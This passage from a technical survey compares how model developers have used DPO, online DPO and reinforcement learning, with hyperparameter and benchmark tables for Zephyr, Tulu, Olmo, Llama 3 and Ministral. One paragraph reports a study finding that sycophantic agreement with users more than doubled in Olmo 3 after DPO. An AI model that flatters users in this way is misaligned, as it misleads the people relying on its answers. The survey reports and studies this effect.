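Online DPO is still fully direct when the labels come from people or from the policy itself. OAIF also qualifies because it doesn't train a reward model, but it depends on an outside scorer at every step. Online DPO with a learned reward model, such as the iterated DPO that Xu and colleagues compared with PPO, keeps the direct loss but loses DPO's main simplification. Using a program to check answers avoids the reward model, but the labels then record correctness instead of human preference. GRPO is not a direct method even with such a program, because it trains on scores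 instead of preferences. Neither is Direct Advantage Regression, despite its name, for the same reason.

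## Which methods model developers use

Developers choose among offline DPO, its online versions and reinforcement learning under limits of time, staff and computing power, and some publish the training recipe behind a released model. These recipes are good evidence that a combination of methods works outside a controlled experiment, but developers rarely publish the alternatives they rejected, so it is hard to tell whether another would have worked better. Most published recipes are for open models, because several leading laboratories disclose little about their training. Developers also copy one another, so three models with the same settings may reflect a single decision.

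### The first settings that worked

When DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open tools, and Lambert recalls that most "aligned" open models had been trained only with SFT. The breakthrough came that autumn with Zephyr, a chat model that Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) built at Hugging Face from Mistral 7B. They ran SFT on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations, then three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback pairs.

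They used GPT-4's labels instead of human ones. They kept β at the DPO paper's default of 0.1 and set the peak learning rate to 0.0000005, a fortieth of their SFT rate. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

Tunstall and colleagues also tested whether the preference stage was necessary. The SFT model scored 6.64 out of 10 on MT-Bench. One pass of DPO raised this to 7.00, while another pass of SFT instead, on the best UltraFeedback answers, lowered it to 6.19. DPO without any SFT scored 4.76, and that model had trouble marking the end of its turn. On the original AlpacaEval, one pass of DPO gained only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The released model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench after three passes of DPO, although it already ranked its training pairs perfectly after the first.

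A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied Zephyr's settings to their Tulu 2 models, which had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They described the low learning rate as "required for stable and effective DPO training". DPO raised AlpacaEval win rates by 8.5 to 11.2 points. But scores on the multilingual test TyDi QA fell by 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 13.5 for the 13-billion and 17.8 for the 70-billion, and the largest model's average over seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1. The paper's claim that DPO did not degrade the models' capabilities holds for English knowledge and programming tests but not for multilingual questions.

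The first *OLMo* (2024) model reused Tulu 2's learning rate, β and three training passes. All three recipes therefore come from Zephyr's, so their agreement is little evidence of whether other settings would have done better.

### How the settings changed

The Allen Institute for AI, which made Tulu 2, later published detailed settings in *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* (2025). Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

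| Model | Loss | β | Learning rate (millionths) | Pairs | Passes | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 60,000 | 3 | GPT-4 |
| Tulu 2, all sizes | DPO | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 60,000 | 3 | GPT-4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.5 | 271,409 | 1 | GPT-4o |
| Tulu 3 70B | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.2 | 334,302 | 1 | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.08 | 150,000 | 1 | stronger model's answer chosen |
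| Olmo 3 Think 32B | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.07 | 200,000 | 1 | stronger model's answer chosen |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | 260,000 | 1 | the same rule for about half, GPT-4.1 for most of the rest |

No row relies on human labels for its preference pairs. β rises from 0.1 to 5 mostly because the loss changes. Length-normalised DPO needs a larger β, by an amount that depends on the length of the answers. For two reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each, a β of 5 is equivalent to only 0.001 in ordinary DPO.

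The Tulu 3 team chose length-normalised DPO after a small search on UltraFeedback, starting from an SFT model that averaged 55.7. Length-normalised DPO scored 57.3 after one pass and 53.4 after three, with the same β and learning rate. The team ran plain DPO only once, for three passes, and it scored 55.2. Training length therefore mattered a great deal, but the search doesn't establish whether plain DPO would have scored lower than the length-normalised version after a single pass.

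The team also compared DPO with PPO later in development. PPO's average scores were slightly lower, and a run used about 14 times as much machine time (about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO). The developers had not tuned the reward model and acknowledged that PPO might improve with more work. They chose DPO because it let them test more datasets. Those tests led to a final mix of pairs that beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Adding new prompts helped, but making more pairs from the same UltraFeedback prompts did not.

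Meta made a similar choice for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. In its 2024 technical report, Meta said that DPO needed less computation than PPO for large models and did better at following instructions. Unlike the Allen Institute, Meta collected human comparisons, and it repeated SFT and DPO over several rounds. It also added an SFT term to the DPO loss. Meta still trained a reward model, but at this stage used it to select the best sampled answers for SFT rather than for reinforcement learning.

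### Pairs without a judge

Olmo 3 Think's developers built preference pairs without asking anyone to compare answers. They took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, assuming the much larger model would usually do better. This method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which holds that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer.

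In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter development model, the SFT model averaged 70.3 on ten tests. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, probably because the model had already learned from better data. DPO on the same answers, paired with a smaller model's, raised the average to 72.9. The developers give this as a main reason for keeping a DPO stage, since DPO can still improve a model using answers that are no longer worth imitating.

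Contrast also mattered when a judge supplied the labels. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers first updated their older pipeline, using stronger models to write the answers and GPT-4.1 to rate them. The new pairs gave an average score of 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the old ones. The developers then had weak models write some of the answers and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, which raised the average to 57.4. Pairs made with the two Qwen3 models gave 57.6, and combining both kinds gave 60.4, which was 8.5 points above the SFT model's 51.9.

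Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on a mathematics test were still rising. The developers therefore held β fixed and searched over the learning rate and the number of pairs.

The developers also limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens in the chat data. This lowered some scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but the model that gave shorter answers did better after the reinforcement learning that followed. They suspect that concise answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer then.

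### DPO before reinforcement learning

Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 both use DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. In Tulu 3, RLVR used about 30,000 mathematics problems and precisely worded instructions, and gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. The pipeline still included a reward model trained on preferences, which was used to initialize the value network for PPO, the algorithm that trained the policy. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order of stages. Its 13-billion-parameter model needed two extra rounds of RLVR because its mathematics scores after the first round were lower than those of an earlier development version.

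The Olmo 3 developers tested whether RLVR makes DPO redundant. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without each stage and averaged ten tests:

| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.2 points even when RLVR followed. This is the most direct published evidence for keeping both stages, but it comes from a single run of 1,000 updates. About a third of the gain comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On some tests that RLVR targets directly, the model trained without DPO scored nearly as high. Longer reinforcement learning might close more of the gap.

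The Instruct models show how the two stages divide the work. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
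| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

DPO produced nearly all the gain in mixed reasoning and all the gain in chat, while reinforcement learning produced all the gain in programming. Mathematics improved in both stages. The chat score fell slightly during reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model had a larger drop, from 69.7 to 59.8, even though the training mix included general chat.

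DPO can also introduce faults that later stages don't remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement with users in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO and persisted through RLVR. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen3 models produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the pairs that GPT had judged. The rule that made a judge unnecessary may therefore have unintentionally made the model more sycophantic.

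### DPO after reinforcement learning

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes Mistral AI's models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reasoning versions go through SFT, then GRPO on mathematics, code and general tasks, and finally online DPO. The developers explain that reasoning models often converse less well, and they use the last stage to correct this. The Instruct versions go directly from SFT to online DPO.

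In this stage a separate reward model estimates the probability p that the first of two new answers is better. Mistral uses this probability in place of a fixed label, weighting the two possible DPO losses:

L = p · L_DPO(first answer chosen) + (1 − p) · L_DPO(second answer chosen)

Mistral's loss has the same form as conservative DPO, but it sets the level of doubt about which answer is better separately for each pair. Mistral also rescales the loss to make it less sensitive to β. An answer that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically loses the comparison, which teaches the model to avoid a fault that might never appear in a fixed dataset.

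Mistral reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than both SFT and offline DPO, but it doesn't publish scores for that comparison or the β, learning rate or number of pairs it used. Online DPO after GRPO clearly improved the 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models on chat tests. The smallest model showed no significant gain on public tests, but Mistral released the DPO version because it did better in internal human evaluations.

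*Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus 1.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, also apply DPO after reinforcement learning and before a final alignment stage. No published experiment compares the two orders on the same model. The choice seems to depend on whether the developer wants DPO to provide a better starting point for reinforcement learning or to improve conversation afterwards.

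### Do recent recipes keep the direct stage?

Many open recipes use direct preference methods, often in an altered form. Lambert lists three from the second half of 2025. SmolLM3 used DPO on reasoning traces after SFT. Liquid AI's LFM2 used length-normalised DPO on partly refreshed answers before a final round of RLVR. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with BCO, the loss for single answers labelled good or bad, on data that a reward model had scored. Mistral's recipe also relies on a reward model for its data.

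A simpler pipeline is also still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that went from SFT to anchored preference optimisation (APO), a relative of DPO, with no separate reward model. Its developers saved 16 checkpoints during APO and averaged their parameters with those of the SFT model. A blend that gave each checkpoint a small share performed best, by a slight but consistent margin, which suggests that a small move away from the SFT model was enough. Customers who adapt existing models can also use DPO, which Microsoft (2026) offers as a hosted service.

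Other developers appear to rely more on reinforcement learning. Alibaba selected preference pairs for Qwen2 in 2024, but according to Mistral, the later Qwen3 went through a stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning and then one on general tasks. Mistral's account does not cover every stage, so Alibaba may not have dropped direct losses altogether.

Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tulu 2, thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one. In his view, it suits recipes like Olmo's, which mix training data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner recipes. He adds that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. This would explain why DPO is common in open recipes but frontier developers seldom mention it, though they might also be keeping their methods secret.
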